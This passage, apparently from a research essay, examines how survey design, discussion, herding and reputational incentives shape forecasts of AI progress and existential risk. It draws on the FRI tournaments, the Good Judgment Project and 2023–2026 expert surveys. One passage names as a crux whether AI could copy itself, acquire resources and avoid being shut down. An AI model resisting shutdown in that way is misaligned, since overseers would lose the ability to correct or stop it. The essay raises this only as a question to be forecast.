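In the second row, the expected share equals the forecaster's probability because that forecaster expects the panel to be unanimous and right. Even then, the best answer depends on the scoring rule. According to titotal, the institute scores these answers by squared error, which rewards reporting the expected share. Under absolute error, the best answers would be the figures in the last column, and the forecaster who gives rapid progress a 23% chance should answer zero.

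Few panellists probably reasoned like this in the middle of a long survey. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, with no reminder at the end of what panellists had to estimate. The report described the question in two ways, both wrong. One of the forecasters, David Mathers, admitted that he had mistaken it for a question about the chance that a scenario would win the most votes. So some answers are probably predicted shares and others are probabilities, and nobody can now tell which are which.

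The institute asked indirectly because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been, which would make a direct question impossible to score, whereas the panel's votes can be counted. Ezra Karger of the institute added that the method separates a stubborn forecaster's own views from what that person expects other experts to say. He also pointed out that the report's five main findings each rest on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepts this and suggests asking for the forecaster's own probability as well as a prediction that can be scored.

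By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the report. It now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The institute made the same change to its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

The correction does not address another of Bouchard's objections. The slow scenario was the lowest option, yet she thought it so ambitious that the chance of AI reaching it by 2030 was well below 1 in 1,000. Respondents might assume that the lowest option was the least progress a sensible person could expect, and raise their own forecasts to fit. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a grant to the institute, replied that the slow scenario would still be the best match if AI fell short of it. He also argued that respondents could not have found it wildly ambitious, because they gave it only 28%. Bouchard answered that people could have used a high figure to dismiss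 the problem just as easily, and that measuring the effect of the options would require a second version of the question.

She is right about the method. Her own forecast looks much weaker, at least for research, because AI's recent results in mathematics already go beyond the slow scenario, though household robots are a harder case. Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, said that some people who read the slow scenario thought it had already been achieved. But a list of options can influence answers whether or not it turns out to be accurate. Murphy said that the panel's surveys include tests of framing and that the institute will publish the results.

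### Formats and figures that suggest an answer

The largest effect on record comes from a test of answer formats that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023. Bouchard reports that people who estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage gave a median of 5%, while those who answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing the odds of some rare events, gave a median of 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower.

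This comparison changed both the answer format and the examples given. People asked for a percentage tend to choose whole numbers between 0 and 100, and few of those are below 5. The examples in the odds version were also a strong hint toward low answers. One was the chance of being killed by lightning, which the institute put at 1 in 300,000, and a person who thinks extinction is less likely than that will answer with odds in the millions. The test can't show which change had the larger effect, or which answer is closer to the truth.

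AI Impacts doubts that its respondents meant something tiny when they gave AI a 5% chance of causing extinction or a similar disaster. Someone who believes 0.0001% but feels they must enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5. Researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of advanced AI gave figures similar to or slightly higher than the others'. These are fair points, and AI Impacts knows of only one study that found an effect of answer format. But the points don't explain why the effect was so large in that study.

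AI Impacts' respondents were also somewhat inconsistent about extinction. Those asked for the chance that "future AI advances" would cause it gave a median of 5%. Others, asked for the chance that it would result from people's inability to control advanced AI, gave a median of 10%. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. Mentioning a specific cause seems to have made the disaster easier to imagine.

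The current figures that organisers provide are the numbers most likely to influence forecasts for the next year or two. In the AI Digest survey, respondents saw an outdated revenue figure of $4.7 billion, and their median forecast was 3.4 times that. The same multiple of the true figure, $6.4 billion, would have given about $22 billion and removed 40% of the error. If respondents had instead added a dollar amount to the starting figure, correcting that figure would have removed only 12% of the error. On the hacking benchmark, the starting score was 10 points too low, and adding the same expected gain to the correct score would have halved the error.

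A low starting figure does not always produce a low forecast. The 55% that the organisers first showed for SWE-bench Verified was out of date within weeks, yet the median forecast was too high. Many respondents had probably heard about o3's higher score, so they may have relied less on the 55%.

Relying on the figure provided would be a bias if forecasters did so even when they had reason to distrust it. A forecaster who multiplies last year's revenue by a sensible growth rate has done nothing wrong if the organisers got last year's revenue wrong. We can't tell from these surveys whether forecasters were biased in this way, because every respondent to a question saw the same kind of reference figure. Organisers could find out by showing the figure to a random half of respondents.

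### Which framing has been more accurate

Nobody seems to have tested whether fixed-years or fixed-probabilities answers are more accurate. Grace and colleagues wrote in their 2024 preprint that they did not know, so they gave the two framings equal weight. Forecasts of HLMI and full automation can't be checked yet, because neither has arrived.

The milestones reached so far are only weak evidence about which framing is more accurate. Researchers surveyed in 2022 dated them too late, so the fixed-probabilities framing, which produces earlier dates, would probably have done better. But the errors in the 2016 survey were evenly divided between too early and too late, so a shift towards earlier dates would have improved some forecasts and worsened others. If a framing does better only when progress is fast, that is little reason to think it draws out better judgement.

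The choice of framing would have made little difference to the biggest surprise. In 2023, researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem, but it took three. If the two framings differed on this question in the same proportion as on HLMI, they would have given about 19 and 38 years, so even the shorter forecast would have been 16 years too long.

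The 2016 survey allows a proper test of which framing produces more accurate forecasts, because it used both and its ten-year forecasts came due in 2026. Researchers could take the probability of each milestone by 2026 from each respondent's curve and compare the two groups' Brier scores. They would have to include the milestones that AI has still not reached, since leaving them out would favour whichever group gave earlier dates. The 32 milestones are also too closely related to count as separate tests.

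## What discussion among forecasters does to their answers

AI Impacts and AI Digest asked people to forecast on their own. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on threats to humanity instead had forecasters argue for four months before giving their final answers. Discussion can improve forecasts by letting people share what they know, or make them worse by leading people to copy one another.

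In AI Digest's survey for 2025, one respondent who knew the true starting figure for revenue could have corrected the outdated figure for everyone else.

According to *A normative theory of luck*, people copy others mainly because they think the others are better informed or because they feel uncomfortable disagreeing with the crowd. Forecasters call it herding when people move towards others' forecasts because those others are visible or respected. Whatever the motive, copying makes people's errors more alike. This can make the average forecast less accurate, because averaging works largely by cancelling out different people's errors.

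### Why a bigger crowd may not help

Francis Galton studied 784 guesses of an ox's weight at a farmers' fair and found that the median was more accurate than the individual guesses. Errors cancel out in this way only if people err in different directions.

Suppose each forecaster's error has a standard deviation of 10 points, and every pair of forecasters' errors has correlation ρ. The error of the average of n forecasts then has a standard deviation of

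10 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

| Number of forecasters | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 6.1 | 8.0 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 7.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

With a correlation of 0.3, the last 990 forecasters improve the average by only 0.6 points.

Discussion can still be worthwhile if it makes individuals accurate enough to offset the higher correlation between their errors. Suppose it raises that correlation in a large crowd from 0.3 to 0.8. The crowd's average stays as accurate as before if each person's typical error falls from 10 points to about 6. If it falls only to 8, the average's typical error rises from 5.5 points to 7.2.

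People in a group can become more accurate by moving towards the group's average, even if they learn nothing about the subject. If the true answer is 70 and five people guess 30, 50, 60, 70 and 90, they are off by 18 points on average. If they all switch to the group's average of 60, each is off by only 10, but the group's average is no more accurate than before. In an experiment reported in *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, people in groups of six guessed proportions over three rounds, and their median error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 and then to 9.8 on a scale of 0 to 100. Some of that improvement may have come from moving towards the average.

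### Seeing other people's estimates

The simplest way to influence people's answers is to show them what others said. When Jan Lorenz and colleagues did this in a 2011 experiment, answers became less diverse, but the group did not become more accurate. Joshua Becker and colleagues found in 2017 that groups became more accurate when everyone had equal influence, but if one person was at the centre of the network, the result depended on how good that person's estimate was.

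In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people in total to try to reconcile such conflicting results. They concluded that the effect of social influence depends on how people's first estimates are distributed as well as on the shape of the network.

Suppose a company's true revenue is $30 billion, and five people guess $10, $20, $30, $40 and $50 billion. Their average is right, so if everyone moves halfway towards one influential member, the average gets worse unless that member said $30 billion. Now suppose four people guess $20 billion and the fifth guesses $200 billion. The average is $56 billion, which is far too high. If everyone moves halfway towards one of the four, it falls to $38 billion, but if they move halfway towards the fifth, it rises to $128 billion.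 Moving towards a randomly chosen member would therefore usually make the first group's average worse and the second group's better.

When most people are wrong in the same direction, seeing one another's answers can also make them too confident. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes how people move towards the most common values, so their answers cluster more tightly around the wrong one and the group seems to agree. An observer would be wrong to take this narrow spread as a sign of certainty.

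### One minute of debate in groups of five

People who talk can exchange reasons as well as numbers. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) tested the effect of discussion on 5,180 people at a live event. A speaker asked eight questions with numerical answers, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and people had 20 seconds to write down each answer. They then formed groups of five, and each group had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of them. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again alone.

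In a study by Navajas and colleagues, discussion reduced individuals' errors by 31% on average. The average of four groups' agreed answers had an error 49% smaller than the average of 1,400 people's first answers. Averaging people's second answers to the questions they had not discussed gave an improvement of less than 3%, so having a second chance to think explains very little of the gain.

Within each group, people's answers became more alike, but the groups' averages moved further apart, so errors could still cancel out between groups. Averaging answers from people who each came from a different group gave 26% less error than averaging the same number of answers from whole groups. Second answers from five people, each from a different group, were more accurate on average than the first answers of the entire audience.

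To find out how groups reached agreement, Navajas and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 people in a laboratory and asked them to rate several descriptions of what they had done. "We shared arguments and reasoned together" scored 7.7 out of 10, while averaging their estimates scored between 3.5 and 5.0, depending on the question. None of seven simple rules for combining the first answers matched the accuracy of the real groups, which is consistent with these ratings, although people may prefer to think of themselves as reasoning.

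These questions had answers that someone could already know or work out from a related fact, such as the height of another tall building. People forecasting next year's AI benchmark scores as a group can share recent results and reasons to expect a slowdown, but none of them can already know the answer.

Navajas and colleagues compare the growing distance between groups to group polarisation, the tendency of a group to reach a more extreme decision than its average member would make alone. One common explanation is that people who lean the same way mostly hear new arguments for their side. Discussion could therefore lead a group that expects rapid AI progress to expect even faster progress, and make a group of sceptics more sceptical. Polarisation did no harm in the auditorium, where the organisers formed groups at random and averaged across them. It would do more harm if all the groups started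 with the same leaning.

### Teams in a real forecasting tournament

The best test with real future events comes from the Good Judgment Project, which identified the first superforecasters in a tournament sponsored by US intelligence. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned people to forecast alone, to forecast alone while seeing the distribution of others' forecasts, or to work in online teams of up to 25. They also gave some people about 45 minutes of training in probability. The first year began in September 2011 and had 85 scored questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by a given date.

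The table gives average Brier scores for that year (lower is better), grouped by when people made the forecast. Mellers and colleagues use the doubled version of the score, so always answering 50% on a yes-or-no question would score 0.50.

| Condition | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Saw others' forecasts, no training | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
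| Team, no training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Saw others' forecasts, probability training | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Team, probability training | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Forecasters did better when they could see others' forecasts, and better still when they worked in a team. Teams' lead over lone forecasters was small in the first week and large in the last, probably because team members shared news as it came in. If so, discussion may help less in AI surveys like AI Digest's, where entrants forecast up to a year ahead and cannot update their answers during the year.

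The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of discussion, because Mellers and colleagues also trained the teams to explain their forecasts, criticise one another constructively and demand good evidence. People who commented more were more accurate, but the correlation was weak (about 0.2), and they may simply have been more diligent. The scores measure individuals' accuracy, so they don't show whether the average of a team's forecasts was more accurate than the average from the same number of people working alone.

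In the second year, Mellers and colleagues put the 60 best forecasters into five teams of 12. In the last week of a question, these teams scored 0.07, compared with 0.16 for ordinary teams (lower is better). It is unclear how much of this success was due to teamwork, because these forecasters were already the best and none of them worked alone for comparison.

Participants received a fixed payment however accurate they were, so sharing a good idea cost them no money. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* reports that rewarding individual success can make people in groups conform more, whereas a single prize for the best forecast encourages them to forecast differently from others.

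### Delphi and the conditions for useful discussion

The Delphi method is an older attempt to get the benefits of discussion without the pressure to conform. Forecasters answer anonymously, a coordinator sends everyone a summary of the answers, often with the reasons for them, and everyone answers again. This usually continues for several rounds. Anonymity makes disagreement less awkward and hides who is senior, but people may still move towards the median because they assume others know more.

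In the Good Judgment Project's second condition, people saw others' forecasts but could not discuss them, which is similar to a Delphi exercise where participants don't share their reasons. This helped less than teamwork did, which suggests that sharing reasons is useful, although the teams' extra training may explain part of the difference.

Pooling forecasts works best when people know different things and write down their own answers before they talk. Keeping groups small and separate also helps, as it did in Navajas and colleagues' experiment. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites research by Baccini and colleagues on groups whose members start with a bias. The result depended on how strong the bias was, and small groups were more likely than large ones to find the truth. Copying is a greater danger when a few people have most of the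 influence or when everyone sees numbers without reasons. *Accuracy-Risk Trade-Off Due to Social Learning in Crowd-Sourced Financial Predictions* mentions evidence that people make their predictions worse after learning how confident others are.

People who follow AI read many of the same announcements and test results, so their errors are probably correlated before they discuss anything. They therefore have less independence to lose by copying one another. In the earlier example, a large crowd whose correlation rose from 0.3 to 0.8 needed individual errors to fall by 39% to stay as accurate. If the correlation rises from 0.6 to 0.8 instead, a fall of 13% is enough. But people who have read the same things also have less new information to share.

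### Four months of argument about extinction

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tried to build useful discussion into its design. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explained its four stages in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024):

1. Participants gave their own forecasts before seeing anyone else's.
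2. They joined teams of similar people, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged these into mixed teams, and participants revised their forecasts again.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts, and participants made their final changes.

Participants explained their reasons at every stage, writing more than five million words. Teammates voted on who made the most useful comments and gave the best explanations, and the winners received cash prizes. The prizes directly rewarded persuasion, though teammates may also have voted for people who told them what they already believed.

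Rewarding accuracy was harder, because nobody can score a forecast about 2100 for decades. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, proposed also scoring people on how well they predict other forecasters' judgements. Organisers can calculate this score at once, but forecasters who share the same mistaken view can still score well.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, experts and superforecasters did not reach agreement, despite hopes that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead them to agree on good forecasts. The AI experts' estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' estimate fell from 0.5% to 0.38%.

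The gap therefore shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times at the start. The superforecasters had moved slightly away from the experts. Group polarisation could explain their move but not that of the experts, who became less extreme. Karger warned against making much of the change. It is statistically significant only if the forecasts are independent, and they are not, because the forecasters had spent months talking to one another. The experts may also have reacted to growing public interest in AI safety during the tournament. The organisers had no comparison group that forecast for four months without discussion.

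Forecasts moved even less on most other questions, including those about the near future. Karger saw people change their minds when someone pointed out a fact they had forgotten. In other exchanges, an expert would cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risks, a superforecaster would dismiss them as "one random philosopher's beliefs", and neither would persuade the other.

### Two months between the worried and the unworried

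One possible explanation is that the participants had not debated AI properly. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many had never heard the arguments about AI and extinction and had too little time to absorb them while covering a dozen other subjects. One participant, Peter McCluskey, wrote that he had been "unprepared to explain why I thought AI was underhyped in 2022".

The institute therefore ran a smaller project in April and May 2023, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the 22 participants. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had taken part in the tournament and thought AI had less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff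 at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended or approved this second group.

The organisers paid participants by the hour for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, partly because the sceptics had extra reading and question sessions with outside experts. Everyone argued on an online forum and had a video call with someone from the other side every two weeks. On these calls, each person had to summarise the other's views, then the two looked for "cruxes", events that would change their minds if they happened by 2030.

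The table gives the median forecasts. Existential catastrophe here means human extinction or a collapse from which humanity doesn't recover for at least a million years.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100: first forecast | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same question: final forecast | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
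| AI exceeds human thinking in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

How much each side moved depends on the scale. In percentage points, the concerned group moved a fifth of the way towards the sceptics, and the sceptics moved less than a thousandth of the way towards the concerned group. On a log-odds scale, where a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is about the same size as one from 10% to 18%, the concerned group moved 5% of the way and the sceptics 3%. But the sceptics' mean forecast fell, from 0.54% to 0.46%.

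Even this small movement owed little to the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs, but three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public were responding to AI. OpenAI had released GPT-4 shortly before the project began, and leading figures in the field were publicly warning about AI's dangers. Only one of the six cited a better understanding of anything, in this case how often other species died out after humans appeared.

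The choice of participants also made large changes unlikely. The organisers recruited people because they disagreed strongly. The sceptics had already spent months in a tournament where they could hear the other side's case, so they may have taken its best arguments into account before giving their first forecast.

### Why they moved so little

Misunderstanding does not seem to be the main reason the two sides kept disagreeing. At the end of the project, each side could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side did. A few participants complained that their opponents had misunderstood them, and people can repeat an argument without appreciating its strength. But Rosenberg and colleagues found little sign that more explanation would have resolved the disagreement.

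The two sides disagreed more about how the world works than about how capable AI would become. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The concerned group started from what happened to less intelligent species after a more intelligent one arrived. These starting points would explain why people who agree that powerful AI is coming disagree so much about the danger. But "worldview" can also be just a label for disagreement that other explanations fail to account for.

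The search for cruxes supports this explanation. The best crux was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world. A typical pair of opponents began 22.7 percentage points apart, and learning the answer would be expected to narrow that gap by only about one point. If the group found these abilities, the gap would widen to about 30 points, because the concerned person would become much more worried and the sceptic hardly at all. If it did not find them, the gap would shrink to about 19 points.

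Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, give more weight to incentives. They suggest that tournament participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views because they had little reason to fear embarrassment over questions that nobody could score for decades. Participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, which fits this explanation but would also fit an honest belief that the danger will come late. Karger and colleagues also found that these participants overestimated how worried others were, which is better evidence of poor judgement because the organisers could check those estimates.

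Distrust of the other side's expertise probably mattered too. One sceptic in the later project wrote that the concerned group spent "too much time in silos that lack ideological diversity". Participants were also asked how their estimates of the risk would change if at least three of five prominent AI safety researchers halved their own. One concerned participant would have gone from 30% to 15%. A sceptic who put the risk at one in a billion would not have changed it, although someone so confident could hardly become less worried.

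Distrust is hard to separate from differences in worldview here, because much of the concerned group's expertise consists of theoretical arguments about machines that don't yet exist. Someone who doubts such arguments has little reason to defer to people who specialise in them. Weak incentives could make both problems worse, but they don't explain why the two groups started so far apart.

### Discussing next year's benchmarks

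Forecasters' failure to agree about extinction is weak evidence about whether discussion improves forecasts of AI's next test scores or revenue. On those questions, people can check many of the relevant facts and will find out within a year who was right. The Good Judgment Project's questions were much more like these, and its teams did well. But no published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to forecast AI benchmarks either alone or after discussion.

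Discussion can correct a mistake only if someone in the group doesn't share it. In the tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about AI's near future, and both were wrong. AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, but even after four months of discussion, the experts had expected this in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035.

On one AI question, discussion seems to have made the experts less accurate. The organisers asked how much the most expensive AI training run would cost in future years. The experts' first forecasts were much higher than the superforecasters', but after discussion the experts came down, while the superforecasters rose only slightly. People who argued for low figures pointed out that costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years and that companies were cutting spending. They also expected cheaper computing and better algorithms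 to offset the growth of models. These arguments were reasonable, but both groups' final forecasts for 2030 already look far too low, and the experts would have done better to keep their first ones. This is only one question, and without a comparison group it isn't certain that discussion caused the change.

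## Forecasting in front of an audience

The forecasters in the 2022 tournament spent four months trying to persuade one another. People who forecast AI progress publicly also have an audience of readers, clients, employers or journalists, who decide whom to believe, hire or quote. Economists have developed theories of how such an audience can change a forecast, and have tested them mainly on predictions of economic growth.

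### Looking well informed

In *The strategy of professional forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) show why even someone who wants a reputation for accuracy can have reason not to forecast honestly. Suppose everyone knows that published trends point to a benchmark score of 50% next year, but one forecaster has private research that points to 70%. If the two kinds of evidence are equally reliable, the honest forecast is 60%.

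1. The audience knows the published trends too. If it assumes that the forecast of 60% is honest, it can work out that the private research pointed to 70%.
2. When the result arrives, the audience judges the forecaster's skill by how close the private research came to it.
3. The forecaster expects a result of about 60%, and so expects the research to look 10 points too high.
4. If the forecaster reports 55% instead, the audience infers that the research pointed to 60%, exactly where the forecaster expects the result to be.

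The forecaster is tempted to shift the forecast towards the consensus. If the audience learns to correct for this, the forecaster has a reason to shift it further, so the audience can't believe any precise number. It can learn only roughly what the forecaster's research showed, such as whether it pointed above or below the consensus.

### Standing out

A forecaster who competes for attention has the opposite incentive. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2012) combines the two motives in one model. In the contest part, the forecasters who name the right value share a prize. A forecaster who moves slightly away from the honest forecast is barely less likely to be right, but would share the prize with fewer people because most rivals are closer to the consensus.

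| What the forecaster wants | Forecast in the example |
|---|---|
| The smallest expected error | 60% |
| To look well informed to an audience that expects honesty | 55% |
| To win a contest with very many similar rivals | about 62.4% |

The two motives cancel out only at one particular balance between them.

Competition for publicity can lead forecasters who believe the same thing to publish different forecasts. Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, assume that all forecasters have the same information. Suppose they agree that growth has a 25% chance of being 1%, a 50% chance of being 2% and a 25% chance of being 3%. If 100 forecasters all say 2%, each has a 50% chance of receiving a hundredth of the publicity for being right. One who switches to 3% has a 25% chance of receiving all of it. If only publicity matters, they keep switching until 25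 say 1%, 50 say 2% and 25 say 3%.

The average is still 2%, so competition for attention makes individual forecasts bolder without making the group too optimistic. The group becomes biased in one direction only if the audience rewards that direction. Marinovic and colleagues cite Hong and Kubik, who found that optimistic stock analysts had more successful careers even after allowing for their accuracy.

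### What economic forecasters did

Laster and colleagues tested their theory on 1,197 forecasts of American growth, published between 1976 and 1995 in the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*. The newsletter's publisher honours the most accurate forecaster at an annual dinner. Independent forecasters, who gain most from publicity, differed from the consensus by an average of 0.82 percentage points. Forecasters at industrial corporations, who mostly advise their own managers, differed by 0.37 points.

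The type of employer explained about 10% of the variation in distance from the consensus, but less than 1% of the variation in direction. This fits the theory that publicity encourages boldness rather than optimism. However, people with unusual views may be more likely to start their own firms, in which case publicity did not cause the boldness.

Marinovic and colleagues used 1,318 growth forecasts that *Business Week* published for 1972 to 2004 to estimate the balance between herding and attention-seeking. Forecasters gave their private information a weight of 0.27, about twice the 0.13 that would have minimised their errors. This is evidence against herding, but it doesn't prove that forecasters were seeking attention. Overconfidence would produce the same result, and differences in forecasters' prior beliefs could make the excess weight look larger than it was.

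Other evidence is mixed. Marinovic and colleagues describe two studies in which financial analysts moved away from the consensus and one that suggests herding. Some research finds more herding among less experienced analysts and in longer-range forecasts. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani found in a laboratory experiment (*Looking into Crystal Balls*) that people who wanted to seem well informed reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain. The theory predicts this, but not everything they observed.

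### From economic growth to AI

None of these studies tested AI forecasts, so applying their results to AI is an assumption. The largest difference is that growth forecasts can be checked against an official figure within about a year, while a forecast of human-level AI may go unscored for decades. In Marinovic and colleagues' model, forecasters who cared only about reputation would repeat the consensus if nobody could ever observe the outcome.

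Laster and colleagues mention a different possibility, the "Rolodex hypothesis". Journalists who want a range of views may keep calling the same reliable optimist and pessimist, whether or not either is right. This would reward extreme AI forecasts most where nobody can check them. A forecaster who always leans the same way would fit this hypothesis better than one whose predicted dates move both earlier and later.

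The audience's own expectations also matter. A forecaster who wants to seem sensible would move towards 2030 among readers who expect human-level AI by then, but towards a later date in a university department that expects it in 2060. Concern for reputation could therefore make close followers of AI too optimistic and other experts too pessimistic, even if both groups privately held the same views.

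### Names and visible crowd forecasts

If an audience distorts forecasts, hiding forecasters' names should change them. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs a survey that keeps names secret, partly so that economists can take extreme positions without feeling pressure to conform. Marinovic and colleagues found that its forecasts were more spread out than those in a named survey, so publishing names may make people more cautious. But forecasters often seem to send the same numbers to both kinds of survey, which weakens the comparison.

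Two small surveys allow a rough comparison of named and anonymous AI forecasts. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report that 21 named participants at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI) gave a 50% chance that AI would do research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045. At a 2011 conference with many of the same people, 35 anonymous respondents gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050. The named group's earlier date could suggest more optimism, but the questions and samples differed, so it is very weak evidence that being named affected the forecasts.

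Showing people the crowd's current forecast can also make the crowd respond too slowly to news, even when every newcomer understands it. Suppose ten people have forecast a benchmark score of 40%, and then a new result convinces ten newcomers that 60% is right. If the newcomers report what they believe, the average of all 20 forecasts rises to 50%. If each instead moves halfway towards the average displayed at the time, it rises only to about 46%.

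Moving towards the crowd can also be sensible, because earlier forecasters may know something that newcomers don't. In the Good Judgment Project's experiment, people who could see others' forecasts were more accurate, but the questions were about geopolitics. A direct test for AI would use the same questions for everyone and randomly vary whether forecasters see the crowd's answer and whether the organisers publish their names, to measure the effect of each.

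### Who gets asked

Groups can differ in their forecasts because of who joins them (selection) or because members change their minds in response to what they hear (influence). Suppose 20% of researchers expect AGI by 2033, and they are five times as likely as the rest to attend a conference about it. They would make up 56% of attendees, so a survey at the door would give a median date of 2033 or earlier through selection alone, before anyone had heard anyone else's opinion.

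An event about AI does not always attract optimists. In 2006, the AI@50 conference at Dartmouth College marked fifty years since the meeting that launched the field. The surviving participants of that meeting attended, along with other prominent researchers and graduate students. Müller and Bostrom published the results of a live vote there on when machines would be able to simulate learning and "every other aspect of human intelligence." Of the 123 voters, 50 said it would take more than 50 years, 50 said never, and only nine expected it within 25 years.

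Question wording mattered with that audience too. On the same day, 46% of voters thought that within 50 years people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought, but only 19% expected machines to simulate all of human intelligence in that time.

Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013. They asked when machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, an easier standard than doing every task better and more cheaply. The table gives each group's median date for a 50% chance of this, the median chance that machines would greatly surpass people within 30 years after that, and the mean chance of an existential catastrophe.

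| Group | Replies | 50% date | Surpass people within 30 years | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
| Most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 8% |

The median for all respondents was 2040, the same as for participants in the AGI conferences, who supplied 42% of the replies. The other three groups' medians were eight to ten years later. That difference is smaller than the 17-year gap between the answers AI Impacts got in 2023 when it asked about high-level machine intelligence in two ways. The groups disagreed more about what would happen afterwards.

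Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences that the first two groups attended, and those groups were also the most likely to reply. Respondents therefore selected themselves twice, when they chose a conference and when they chose to answer. The talks may also have influenced the answers, since the survey of the AGI group began about ten days after its meetings. Only answers from the same people before and after the meetings could show how much the talks changed their views.

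In February 2026, organisers surveyed leaders in AI safety and existential risk before a summit for them. The 59 people who agreed to have their answers published gave a median date of 2033 for a 50% chance of AGI. Their median probability that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose control of its future before 2100 was 25%. The summit can't have influenced these earlier answers, but many of the attendees may already have shared ideas. People who think AGI is far away are also less likely to make AI safety their career.

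A few months later, the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The two surveys defined AGI differently, so selection may not explain the whole 17-year gap.

Some people outside AI safety also expect short timelines. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most of its respondents expected AGI-like systems within a few years. This makes it less likely that short timelines come only from one close-knit community, although people in national security also read forecasts by AI companies and researchers.

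Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) compared the company's staff with American adults. In August, 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so ignorance of current systems does not seem to explain the gap. People who expect rapid progress may be more likely to join an AI company. Once there, they see unreleased models, hear colleagues' views and have a financial interest in the company's success.

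A selected group can still be right. People who join an AI company because they correctly understood the technology early should forecast better than the public. In AI Digest's survey for 2025, respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast benchmarks about as accurately as the others did. Expecting it that early showed that they were an unusual group, but not that their judgement was worse.

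### November 2026

Several well-known forecasters brought their dates forward within weeks of each other in November 2026. After spending three months inside Anthropic, METR had just published its estimate that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project then published new forecasts of when an AI would be so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

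Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cited the same METR report three days later. Patel's other reasons included AI's progress in fields where people can check the answers and three months of debates. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported on experts' new forecasts and linked them to AI speeding up research. Sentinel, a forecasting group, also moved its date.

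| Forecaster | Earlier view | View in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | The most bullish author gave AI that could replace human AI researchers a 50% chance before 2029 | All the authors think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down |
| Dwarkesh Patel | Superintelligence was probably at least most of a decade away | AI will match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030 |
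| Sentinel | Superhuman AI in 2031 | About 2028 |

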